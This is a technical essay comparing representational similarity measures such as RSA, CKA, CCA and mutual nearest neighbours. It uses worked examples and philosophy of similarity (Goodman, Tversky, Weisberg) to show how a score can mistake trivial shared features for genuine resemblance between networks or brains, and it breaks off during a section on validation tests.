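# Representational similarity measures: telling genuine resemblance from trivial shared features

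## What representational similarity measures compute

A representational similarity measure takes the internal activity of two systems, recorded on the same inputs, and returns a number for how similar that activity is. Neuroscientists use such measures to compare brain regions, individuals and species with one another and with computational models. Machine learning researchers use them to compare the layers of a neural network, or whole networks that differ in design, training data or starting weights. The two fields rarely cited each other while developing these measures. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher et al., 2023) surveyed more than thirty measures, and *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha et al., 2025) put the total at over 100.

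Researchers use these scores to support large claims, such as that a vision model processes images as visual cortex does, or that different kinds of networks converge on a common representation as they grow. Such claims compare a model (the network under assessment) with a target (the network or brain it supposedly resembles). Any two systems share many features for reasons unrelated to the claim. The model and target received the same inputs, may both have thousands of units, and may both respond to something as simple as sentence length. These are trivial shared features. A genuine resemblance is a shared property that the claim is about and that remains after the analyst has excluded the trivial explanations. Whether a score can separate the two depends first on what its formula counts.

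### Why units do not line up

An analyst presents $n$ inputs to the model and records the activity of $p$ of its units. The recordings form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per input, and $p$ columns, one per unit. The target, given the same inputs in the same order, yields a second matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. For a brain, the columns are neurons, electrodes or voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner resolves). The field calls such a matrix a representation. Most of the formulas below assume that the analyst has centred each column by subtracting its average over the inputs.

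Comparing $X$ and $Y$ column by column fails because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes $X$ but not the function the network computes. The widths $p$ and $q$ usually differ as well. With brains the problem is worse, since nobody has a list that pairs voxels with artificial units. A 2013 review, *Representational geometry*, notes that establishing such a mapping is difficult and generally takes a separate experimental data set.

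Information can also spread over many units at once. A typical next layer computes $\sigma(XW+\beta)$, where $X$ holds the activations and $W$ the layer's weights. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the output the same. Similarity measures differ in whether they treat $X$ and $XA$ as the same representation. A measure is invariant to a change if, by design, that change doesn't affect its score. The common invariances can be roughly ordered by how many changes they include. Reordering the units is the mildest change. Orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) include reordering and preserve every distance between inputs. Invertible linear maps include orthogonal transformations but can also stretch some directions and squeeze others. The more changes a measure is invariant to, the fewer differences it can detect.

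### Measures that compare relations between inputs

When there is no correspondence between the units of two systems, an analyst can work out how the inputs relate to one another within each system, then compare the two sets of relations.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, does this with distances. For each system the analyst fills in a representational dissimilarity matrix. In the description given by *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, this is a square symmetric table with the stimuli along both sides and zeros on the diagonal, in which each other entry states how far apart two activity patterns lie. RSA is the correlation between the entries of the two tables:

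$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(d^X_{ij},\;d^Y_{ij}\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j .$$

The shared feature here is distance. If two photographs lie far apart in the model, they should lie far apart in the target. Researchers can choose both the distance measure and the correlation used to compare the distances. Many studies use Spearman's correlation, which keeps only the rank order of the distances. Some measure distance as Euclidean distance, and others as one minus the correlation between two activity patterns. The second option makes the score sensitive to rotation, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, because correlating two patterns involves subtracting each pattern's mean over units, and a rotation changes that mean.

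Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products between inputs where RSA usually compares distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. With centred columns, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator has two equivalent readings. It is the sum of squared dot products between every unit of the model and every unit of the target, and it is also the agreement between two tables of similarities between inputs, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

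CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activity varies most. Each pair of principal directions, one from each system, contributes its squared overlap multiplied by the variance along both. A few strong directions can therefore largely determine the score. In the last hidden layer of the image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues studied, the two networks were similar along roughly ten directions, and the data had ten classes.

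RSA and CKA have separate literatures but are closely related. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that RSA on squared Euclidean distances equals linear CKA exactly if the analyst first centres the distance tables, so that every row and column sums to zero, and then compares them by cosine similarity. Without centring, the two measures can differ. Suppose that in one system the first two of three inputs coincide and the third lies at distance 1 from them, while in the other system the third lies halfway between the first two, at distance 1 from each. The squared distances, starting with the first pair, are (0, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 1). CKA is zero, but the cosine similarity between the uncentred lists is one third, which Williams notes is the lowest value possible for three points in a plane.

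Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) discards the distances and keeps only the identity of the closest inputs. Let $N_k^X(i)$ be the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in the model, and $N_k^Y(i)$ the same for the target. Then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

The shared feature is a neighbour. If the model places a picture of a heron closest to a picture of a stork, the target should too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that how close they are does not matter. Ties need a fixed rule, which *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) includes in its definition. The choice of $k$, the number of neighbours compared, matters more. Huh and colleagues used $k=10$ in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which made the measure popular. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score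 trivially approaches 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set, because every input then becomes a neighbour of every other.

### Measures that match directions or units

A second approach keeps the columns and searches for a transformation that aligns one matrix with the other. Measures of this kind differ in how flexible the transformation can be.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows a great deal. It finds a weighted sum of model units and a weighted sum of target units that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With $\rho_i$ as the correlation of the $i$-th pair and $p\le q$, the usual summaries are

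$$\bar\rho=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2 .$$

The shared features that CCA finds are directions in activity space, and a low-variance direction counts as much as a high-variance one. Two variants try to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first drops the weakest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain average of the canonical correlations $\rho_i$ with the weighted average $\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i/\sum_i\alpha_i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the sum, over all model units, of the absolute dot product between the unit's responses and the $i$-th canonical variable, so directions that account for more of the raw activity get more weight.

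Linear predictivity, a standard tool in comparisons with brains, fits the target as a linear function of the model and reports the share of variance explained:

$$R^2(X\to Y)=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert Y-XB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}.$$

Some papers instead report the correlation between fitted and actual activity. The shared feature is again a direction, but the requirement applies only one way. Every direction in which the target varies must be recoverable from the model, while the model may contain any amount of material that the target lacks. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ therefore generally changes the score.

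Procrustes distance permits only a rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\big(\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*\big)^{1/2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. It is a distance, so low values mean high similarity. When the widths differ, Wu and colleagues pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. What has to match is the whole cloud of points, shape and size included, after the best possible turn.

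Soft matching is the strictest of the group, because it insists on units. After centring and rescaling both matrices, it computes

$$d(X,Y)=\Big(\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns and $P_{ij}\ge 0$ says how much of model unit $i$ goes to target unit $j$. Each model unit hands out a total of $1/p$ and each target unit receives $1/q$. With equal widths this reduces to the best one-to-one pairing. A high degree of similarity then means that individual units in the two systems respond to the same inputs, which none of the other measures requires.

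The table shows what each measure computes and which changes do not affect its score. It combines the invariances listed by Kornblith and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues.

| Measure | Shared feature | Reordering of units | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distances | distance between inputs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, correlation distances | distance between inputs | yes | no | yes | no |
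| Linear CKA | similarity between inputs, weighted to strong directions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| mKNN | nearest neighbour | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CCA | direction | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | strong direction | yes | yes | yes | only if the retained directions stay the same |
| PWCCA | direction, weighted by activity | yes | no | yes | no |
| Linear predictivity | direction, one way | yes | yes | yes | on the predicting side only |
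| Procrustes | position of inputs after rotation | yes | yes | only after rescaling to equal norm | no |
| Soft matching | unit | yes | no | yes | no |

One entry, PWCCA, differs from the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, which lists it as sensitive even to reordering units. Its weights are sums over units, so reordering the units doesn't change them.

Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should be invariant to every invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo such a map. Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections. First, they proved that under any measure with this invariance, all full-rank representations with at least as many units as inputs score the same against any third representation, because some invertible linear map always carries one of them onto another. Linear predictivity has the same problem unless the analyst scores the fit on held-out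 inputs, because a wide enough model can fit any target perfectly. Second, they observed that networks trained from different random weights end up with similar large principal components, so the relative strength of directions carries information that a fully invariant measure discards. Mutual information is invariant to all invertible transformations, including nonlinear ones, so it takes the same value for every pair of layers in a network whose layers are all invertible.

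### Four inputs, two answers

Two of these measures can give very different results, even in a small example with four inputs, P, Q, R and S, and two representations of two units each.

| Input | Model, unit 1 | Model, unit 2 | Target, unit 1 | Target, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Q | −10 | 11 | −11 | 10 |
| R | 10 | −11 | 11 | −10 |
| S | −10 | −11 | −11 | −10 |

In both systems, the inputs sit at the corners of a nearly square rectangle, which is 20 wide and 22 tall in the model and 22 wide and 20 tall in the target.

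RSA correlates the model's six squared distances with the target's. In the model, PQ and RS are 400, PR and QS are 484, and the diagonals PS and QR are 884. In the target, PQ and RS are 484, PR and QS are 400, and the diagonals are again 884. Both lists have a mean of 589.3, so the deviations are −189.3, −105.3 and 294.7. The products of paired deviations sum to 253,429, and the squared deviations in either list sum to 267,541. The correlation is the ratio of these sums, about 0.95.

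With $k=1$, mKNN checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbour in the model and the target. In the model, P and Q are nearest to each other, and so are R and S. In the target, P pairs with R and Q with S. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the score is 0.

Linear CKA gives 0.98, while CCA and linear predictivity give 1, because stretching one unit and shrinking the other turns the model into the target. With Spearman's correlation, the RSA score falls from 0.95 to 0.5, because the short and middle distances have swapped ranks. Which score is right depends on what the analyst means to claim. The two systems are almost identical in the broad layout of the inputs, but they always differ in which input they treat as most like P.

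It is just as easy to build an example where the measures disagree in the opposite direction. If P, Q, R and S lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 12 in the model and at 2, 0, 11 and 10 in the target, every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so mKNN is 1, but RSA with Spearman's correlation is only 0.43.

### The layer-matching test of 2019

Because similarity measures can give different answers, Kornblith and colleagues devised a test where they knew the right one. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random starting weights. Then, for each layer in one copy, they searched another copy for the layer with the highest similarity score. They reasoned that a sound measure should give the highest score to the layer at the same depth.

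Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for five variants of CCA. Guessing at random among the nine layers tested, which excluded the final output layer, would succeed about 11% of the time. Much of linear CKA's accuracy came from normalisation, since the same quantity without CKA's denominator reached only 22.2%. CKA later became a dominant tool for comparing deep networks.

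The gap depended partly on the type of network tested. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformer encoders, the architecture behind today's language models, every measure passed. Depending on where in a layer they measured activity, the squared version of CCA found the right layer 88% to 95% of the time, and linear CKA did so 74% to 96% of the time.

A larger problem is that the test uses only the order of the scores, so passing it does little to show whether a score of 0.95 is high. A measure that returned 0.95 for matching layers and 0.94 for all others would pass, and adding a large constant to every score would not change the result. This matters for CKA because Murphy and colleagues found that the uncorrected formula gives high values even to pairs of random matrices when units far outnumber inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen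 and Brbić, 2026) reports non-zero baselines for raw scores more generally.

The test also includes no pair of networks that should score as dissimilar, since all ten copies share an architecture, a training set and a task. Layers at the same depth have the same number of channels and take in the same area of the image, so a measure could match layers correctly from these shared features alone, regardless of what the networks learned. Murphy and colleagues also cite work by Davari and colleagues in which targeted manipulations of the activations shifted CKA values arbitrarily while the network's behaviour stayed the same. The 2019 result is good evidence that CKA locates corresponding layers in small convolutional networks, but the experiment was not designed to show that a high CKA value between a model and a brain indicates genuine resemblance.

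### Random networks as a basic comparison

To check how much of a similarity score comes from training, an analyst can first repeat the comparison with a random network, whose weights are random or scrambled so that it retains little or nothing learned. The analyst can use the untrained architecture at its initial weights, or shuffle the weights of a trained network, which preserves their overall distribution. Both methods keep the layers, widths, inputs and data processing the same. If the random network scores about as high against the target as the trained model does, training contributes little to the score.

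A random network is a useful control because it usually scores higher against the target than unrelated data would. Two nearly identical photographs produce nearly identical activations even through random weights, so every layer keeps some of the similarity between the raw inputs. The random network therefore tests whether learning adds anything to that similarity. Other controls remove the link to the inputs. A matrix of random numbers never had one, and shuffling the rows of the target keeps the structure of its activity but breaks the link between each row and its input. Murphy and colleagues used both of these controls, which test whether a score exceeds what unrelated data would produce.

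Kornblith and colleagues included such a comparison in 2019. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes, and averaged the similarity scores at each layer. In the early layers, CKA scores were high between networks trained on different collections and much lower between trained and untrained networks. This is evidence that architecture alone did not produce the high scores between trained networks. It doesn't show which learned property did, because two networks that had learned only to respond to overall brightness would also be more similar to each other than to an untrained network.

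## Deciding which shared features count

Two networks that both respond to overall brightness have something in common. An analyst who wants to discount this similarity needs a reason to treat brightness as trivial and, say, object category as important. Counting everything the networks share can't provide that reason, because when every possible feature is counted, any two things are exactly as alike as any other two.

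### Why counting fails

Quine (1969) objected that counting shared properties can't explain why a swan is more like another swan than like a duckling until we decide what counts as a property. If every set of things counts as one, the count doesn't distinguish the two pairs, because any two things belong together to any number of sets.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972; French translation, Goodman, 2020) that counting shared properties cannot show which things are more similar. If things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. Comparing the number of shared properties also fails, because any two things share the same number. Goodman treated a property as membership of a class. In a universe of three things, any two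 belong together to exactly two classes, one containing just that pair and the other containing all three. With $n$ things, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties out of a total of $2^n-1$. In an infinite universe these numbers all become infinite, and Goodman concluded that they are still equal.

Satosi Watanabe had used logic to reach much the same result in a 1969 book. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson reconstructs the proof using predicates (phrases such as "is white") instead of classes, to avoid assuming from the start that every collection of things defines a property.

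The proof allows predicates to be combined freely using "not", "and" and "or". Logicians call the most specific consistent predicates that result atoms. For the roll of a die, the atoms are "lands one" to "lands six". Every other predicate is equivalent to a list of atoms joined by "or", so "lands even" means "lands two, four or six". With $n$ atoms there are therefore $2^n$ predicates, one for each possible list, including the empty list, which nothing satisfies. An object satisfies exactly one atom and every predicate whose list includes that atom. Two objects with different atoms share the predicates whose lists include both atoms. Each of the other $n-2$ atoms can be on the list or off it, so every such pair shares $2^{n-2}$ predicates.

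With four objects A, B, C and D, each with its own atom, there are $2^4=16$ possible properties. (Goodman's total would be 15, because he leaves out the empty class.) A and B share the four that correspond to {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. A and C also share four, those for {A, C}, {A, B, C}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}, and so does every other pair. For any pair, four more properties belong only to the first object, four only to the second, and four to neither. The two objects therefore share 4 of the 12 properties that at least one of them has, or one third. This proportion is the same for any finite number of objects.

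The following four hypothetical units show how logical combinations erase the differences between pairs.

| Unit | Responds to faces | Responds to red | Responds to both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

In the first two columns, units 1 and 2 agree once and units 1 and 4 never agree. With the third column included, every pair agrees exactly once. Logic alone gives no grounds for excluding the third column, even though it looks contrived. Someone who started with the first and third columns would have to define "responds to red" as having matching entries in those two. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated his duckling and Goodman's "grue" as cases of one general theorem. "Grue" is an invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.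 A speaker who grew up with it would find "green" just as contrived.

One response is that only some predicates correspond to real properties. Blumson argues that several ways of selecting those predicates fail. Dropping predicates that nothing satisfies leaves the proportion of shared properties at one third. Keeping only the atoms makes it zero for any two different objects, because they share no atom. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted "and" properties but rejected "not" and "or" properties, and his rules leave each object with a single property, so different objects again share none.

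Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them. Giving a weight of one to the properties on a shorter list and zero to the rest has the same effect as using only that list, so weighting can do anything that shortening can. Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Goodman tied them to people's interests, while David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. An analyst can be mistaken about the weights if Lewis is right, but if Goodman is right, the weights can only suit or fail to suit a purpose.

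Goodman doubted that the importance of features was stable enough to settle much about which ones count. A bystander at an airport may sort luggage by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about weight and the owner about destination. Two glasses of clear liquid look more like each other than like a glass of red liquid. But if one clear liquid is water, the other is hydrochloric acid, and the red one is water with vegetable dye, a thirsty person will group the two glasses of water together.

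### Two formulas with weights

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, built weights into the definition of similarity. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of features of objects $a$ and $b$. His contrast model is

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A),$$

where $A\cap B$ contains the common features, $A-B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient a group of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (none of them negative) set how much each group counts. In Tversky's account, people faced with a task first extract a short list of relevant features from everything they know about an object. Watanabe's full list of predicates never enters the comparison.

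Tversky derived the formula from assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity. One is that adding a common feature or removing a distinctive one increases similarity, so the capital letter E is more like F than like I. Another, independence, is that if two of the three groups of features make one pair more similar than another, they do so whatever the third group contains, as long as it is the same for both pairs.

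Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ, $a$ may resemble $b$ more than $b$ resembles $a$. Tversky reports that people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. The difference $S(a,b)-S(b,a)$ equals $(\alpha-\beta)\big(f(B-A)-f(A-B)\big)$, which is positive if $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ and $b$ has the more salient distinctive features.

Tversky also gave a ratio model, which keeps the score between 0 and 1:

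$$S(a,b)=\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)} .$$

If $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $f$ counts features, this is the proportion that equals one third for every pair in Watanabe's theorem. Weighting some features more than others lets the proportion differ between pairs. But Tversky was describing how people judge similarity, and the features people notice may not be the ones that make a resemblance between a network and a brain genuine. He also warned that any test of his assumptions depends on how the researcher describes the features, since independence can hold under one description and fail under another.

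The philosopher Michael Weisberg adapted Tversky's approach to scientific models, first in *Getting Serious About Similarity* (2012) and then in his book *Simulation and Similarity* (2013). The weights in his version reflect a scientist's purpose. He divides features into attributes, which are the states a system shows, and mechanisms, which are the rules that bring those states about. With $M$ for the model's features, $T$ for the target's, and the subscripts $a$ and $m$ for attributes and mechanisms, Weisberg (2015), in *Biology and Philosophy symposium on Simulation and Similarity*, gives the formula as

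$$S(m,t)=\frac{\theta f(M_a\cap T_a)+\rho f(M_m\cap T_m)}{\theta f(M_a\cap T_a)+\rho f(M_m\cap T_m)+\alpha f(M_a-T_a)+\beta f(M_m-T_m)+\gamma f(T_a-M_a)+\delta f(T_m-M_m)} .$$

The numerator contains the features that the model and target share. The denominator adds the features only the model has ($\alpha$ and $\beta$) and those only the target has ($\gamma$ and $\delta$).

The scientist's purpose affects the result in several places. Deciding which part of the world to study fixes the set of features under comparison, the function $f$ says how important each feature is, and the Greek letters say which kinds of match and mismatch count. In what Weisberg calls how-possibly modelling, the scientist only wants some mechanism that could produce the target's attributes. All the mechanism terms then get a weight of zero, and with the remaining features counted equally the formula shrinks to

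$$\frac{\lvert M_a\cap T_a\rvert}{\lvert M_a\cap T_a\rvert+\lvert M_a-T_a\rvert} .$$

This version doesn't penalise attributes that the model misses. A model with one correct attribute and no incorrect ones scores a perfect 1, even if the target has fifty others.

### How the weights reverse a ranking

Suppose an analyst wants to know which of two vision models more closely resembles a region of visual cortex, and everyone agrees on the facts in this invented table.

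| Feature | Kind | Target | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups pictures by category | attribute | yes | yes | yes |
| Responds alike wherever the object appears | attribute | yes | yes | no |
| Early units see only a small patch | mechanism | yes | no | yes |
| Later stages feed back to earlier ones | mechanism | yes | no | yes |
| All patches interact in a single step | mechanism | no | yes | no |

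With all the Greek letters in Weisberg's formula set to 1, only the importance of the features varies. If the claim is that the model organises pictures as the brain region does, the analyst might give each attribute a weight of 4 and each mechanism a weight of 1. Model 1 then shares features worth 8, has one extra feature worth 1 and lacks two worth 2 in total, so it scores 8/11, or 0.73. Model 2 scores 6/10, or 0.60.

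If the claim is instead that the model processes pictures by the same steps, the weights might be 1 for each attribute and 4 for each mechanism. With the systems unchanged, Model 1's score falls to 2/14, or 0.14, and Model 2's rises to 9/10, or 0.90. The ranking also reverses under Tversky's contrast model with its three parameters set to 1. Model 1 scores 5 and Model 2 scores 2 with the earlier weights, but they score −10 and 8 with the new ones.

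Trivial shared features can inflate similarity scores. Suppose the analyst in the same example adds a hundred features that all three systems have, such as "contains more than 1,000 units" and "contains more than 1,001 units", and gives each a weight of 1. Under the second claim, Model 1 now scores 102/114, or 0.89, and Model 2 scores 109/110, or 0.99. Model 1 was a poor match for the target but now looks like a good one, and the gap between the models has shrunk from 0.76 to 0.10. The analyst can restore the original scores by giving the added features a weight of zero, but has to know that they are there.

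### Objections to feature matching

The table has a yes or no for every feature. Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, questioned whether real comparisons work like that. One of her examples, which Weisberg discusses in his reply, is the Bay Model, a hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay. Under Weisberg's account, to say that the model and the real bay share a feature, we have to define an awkward one, such as having a Froude number (which relates a flow's speed to its depth) within 0.1 of the real bay's. Parker found it more natural to say that the two Froude numbers are similar.

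Weisberg replied that features can be ranges, and that any reported measurement is already a range because its precision is limited. He also defended treating each feature as either shared or not. Quine and Goodman had demanded an explanation of similarity in other terms, and an explanation that relied on features being similar would not meet that demand.

Parker also asked whether the account was meant to explain the relation that makes successful models succeed, the relation that generally holds between models and targets, or the judgements that scientists make. Weisberg answered that it addresses all three. But the three can differ. For example, scientists might agree on weights, compute a high score and still have a model that predicts badly.

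In *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, Khosrowi (2018) asked what "shared" could mean if models succeed because they share features with their targets. Requiring identical features is too strict. Useful models simplify and approximate, so many of them would share almost nothing with their targets.

Requiring features to be close enough, as Weisberg's ranges do, works only for quantities, and somebody has to set the threshold. For a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, engineers can use physics to work out how closely the shape must match. For a simulated financial market, nobody knows how accurate the traders' learning speed has to be, and researchers build the model partly to find out. Setting the threshold wherever the model happens to succeed would make the explanation circular. The thresholds can also depend on one another, since an exact learning speed may be useless if the traders'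 attitude to risk is badly wrong.

If shared features only have to be similar, the account explains similarity in terms of similarity. Khosrowi still thinks this is the best reading for some qualitative features, such as the T-shaped junctions in DNA. He proposes a pluralist version in which the standard for counting a feature as shared depends on the kind of feature, the model and the goal. This is sensible, but it means the analyst has to make one more decision before interpreting a score.

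The remaining objection is to weighting features independently. Weisberg's function $f$ gives each feature its own weight, regardless of which others are present. He did this to keep the account usable, because twenty features then need only twenty weights, whereas weighting every combination separately would take more than a million. Parker offered a possible counterexample in which a modeller wants to predict a quantity C, and an overestimate of B can make up for an underestimate of A. Whether an error in A matters then depends on B. Weisberg answered that the modeller should put the weight on predicting C and give little to A and B, which are only means to that end. For genuine trade-offs, he allowed the modeller to drop the independence assumption or combine the linked features into one. His first answer works when the claim is about outputs, but it helps less in comparing representations,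 where the claim is about internal quantities.

Fang, in *Holistic Modeling*, argues that there is a more basic problem, because scientists often judge a model as a whole. His example is a model of gas exchange in leaves by Bill Shipley and Martin Lechowicz. It links five variables, including leaf nitrogen, the rate of photosynthesis and how readily gas passes through the leaf's pores, in a causal network. To test it, researchers derive how the variables should vary together, adjust the free parameters until the predicted pattern is as close as possible to the observed one, and calculate how probable the remaining discrepancy would be if the model were correct. The probability was 0.45, well above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so the model passed. The test never involved matching the variables one at a time and adding up the results.

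Fang is right that this procedure isn't a sum over separate features. He is less convincing when he argues that a scientist who gives one variable a high weight must do the same for every variable causally connected with it. Someone who needs a model only for photosynthesis can care about that variable and treat the others as means. The leaf test also isn't a measure of resemblance in itself, since a poor model can pass it when the data set is small. Fang anticipates the reply that the whole network could count as one compound feature. He answers that this gives up on matching separate features, and he has a point, because the formula could then be used only to check whether the whole structure matched.

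### Invariances as a choice of weights

Applying the ideas of Goodman, Tversky and Weisberg to CKA and RSA extends their arguments, which were not about these measures, but the parallel is close. A measure gives zero weight to whatever it is invariant to, because that can't affect the score. A measure that ignores rotation, for example, gives no weight to what individual units respond to. A measure's formula also determines how much the remaining features count. Linear CKA favours high-variance directions, while CCA treats all directions equally.

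For mKNN the correspondence is exact. Take the features of an input to be its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $A$ as its set of neighbours in the model and $B$ as its set in the target. Both sets have $k$ members, so

$$\frac{\lvert A\cap B\rvert}{k}=\frac{2\lvert A\cap B\rvert}{\lvert A\rvert+\lvert B\rvert},$$

which is Tversky's ratio model with $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$ and $f$ as a simple count. The final score averages this over the inputs.

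Linear predictivity resembles another of Tversky's special cases. With the target as $a$, the model as $b$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the ratio model becomes $f(A\cap B)/f(A)$, the share of the target's features that the model also has. Extra features in the model don't lower this ratio, just as extra activity in a network doesn't lower $R^2$. The match is looser here because linear predictivity measures explained variance, which isn't divided into separate features.

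Khosrowi's and Fang's objections also apply to these measures. Khosrowi asks what counts as shared, and the answer differs between measures. mKNN counts a neighbour only if it is the identical input, while in RSA a small change in a distance usually changes the score only slightly. Fang's worry about independence applies to RSA because its distances overlap. A set of 100 pictures has 4,950 pairwise distances, and changing the activity pattern for one picture can alter 99 of them.

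In Weisberg's account, a scientist chooses the weights to suit a purpose, but in a similarity measure the formula and the data determine them, regardless of what the analyst wants to claim. If activity varies most along a direction that tracks brightness or sentence length, linear CKA gives that direction the most weight. Using linear CKA to support a claim about object categories therefore assumes that the strongest directions are related to categories, and the analyst should check that assumption.

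### Writing down the claim first

An analyst who chooses the weights after seeing the systems can get almost any score. *Holistic Modeling* includes a toy calculation meant only to introduce Weisberg's formula. It gives the shared mechanism a value of 0.81 and the two kinds of mismatch 0.05 and 0.09, so the similarity is 0.81/0.95, or about 0.85. Fang notes that on Weisberg's account the scientists could call the model good enough. But the high value for the matches and the low values for the mismatches guaranteed a high score. Weights are informative only if the analyst sets them before finding out which features match.

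Before computing a representational similarity score, the analyst can write down the claim, the features it concerns and a rival explanation for a high score. The claim might be that a vision model groups photographs by object category the way a region of visual cortex does. If the claim is about a family of networks, the analyst should also specify whether it concerns each pair or the family together. Goodman imagined three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Every pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, high scores for every pair among ten networks could come from different shared features in different pairs.

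For the claim about photographs, only the distances between categories are relevant, not the responses of single units or the arrangement of pictures within a category. Being this specific can make a similarity score unnecessary. Goodman pointed out that calling two things similar in having a certain property only means that they both have it. If the claim is just that both systems separate animals from vehicles, the analyst can test each system directly. A similarity score is more useful when the shared feature is a pattern too complicated to state in a sentence, such as the relative positions of fifty categories.

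The analyst should name, as the rival explanation, a trivial shared feature that could produce the same score. For example, if photographs of animals contain more grass than photographs of vehicles, two systems that respond only to the amount of green would also separate the categories. The analyst should then record a result that would distinguish the two explanations. Systems that respond only to green should place a car parked on a lawn with the animals, while systems that group by category should place it with the other vehicles.

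## Choosing a measure that tells known cases apart

After writing down the claim and its rival explanation, an analyst can choose a measure by trying the candidates on pairs of representations whose relation is already known. A suitable measure gives high scores to pairs that match in the respect the claim is about, and low scores to pairs that don't. The 2019 layer-matching test checked only the first requirement, because it contained no pair of networks that should have scored as dissimilar.

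It is hard to find pairs of representations whose similarity is already known. To create or identify such pairs, researchers have damaged representations on purpose, trained networks to differ in a chosen way, grouped networks by architecture, and compared networks' behaviour. Each method depends on an assumption about which differences matter, and the ranking of the measures changes with that assumption.

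### Damaged copies and different seeds

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" from statistics. A measure is sensitive if its score responds to changes that alter what a representation can be used for, and specific if its score doesn't respond to other changes. Their first tests used BERT, a 2018 language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 units.

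One test of specificity used pairs of BERT models trained from different random seeds. It compared each layer of one model with every layer of both, averaging over five such pairs. Networks like these make very similar predictions, so the two versions of layer 7 should be close. Under PWCCA, they were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own network. Under CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart in the other network than to layers 4 and 10 in its own. Procrustes made the same distinction only for layers four or five steps apart.

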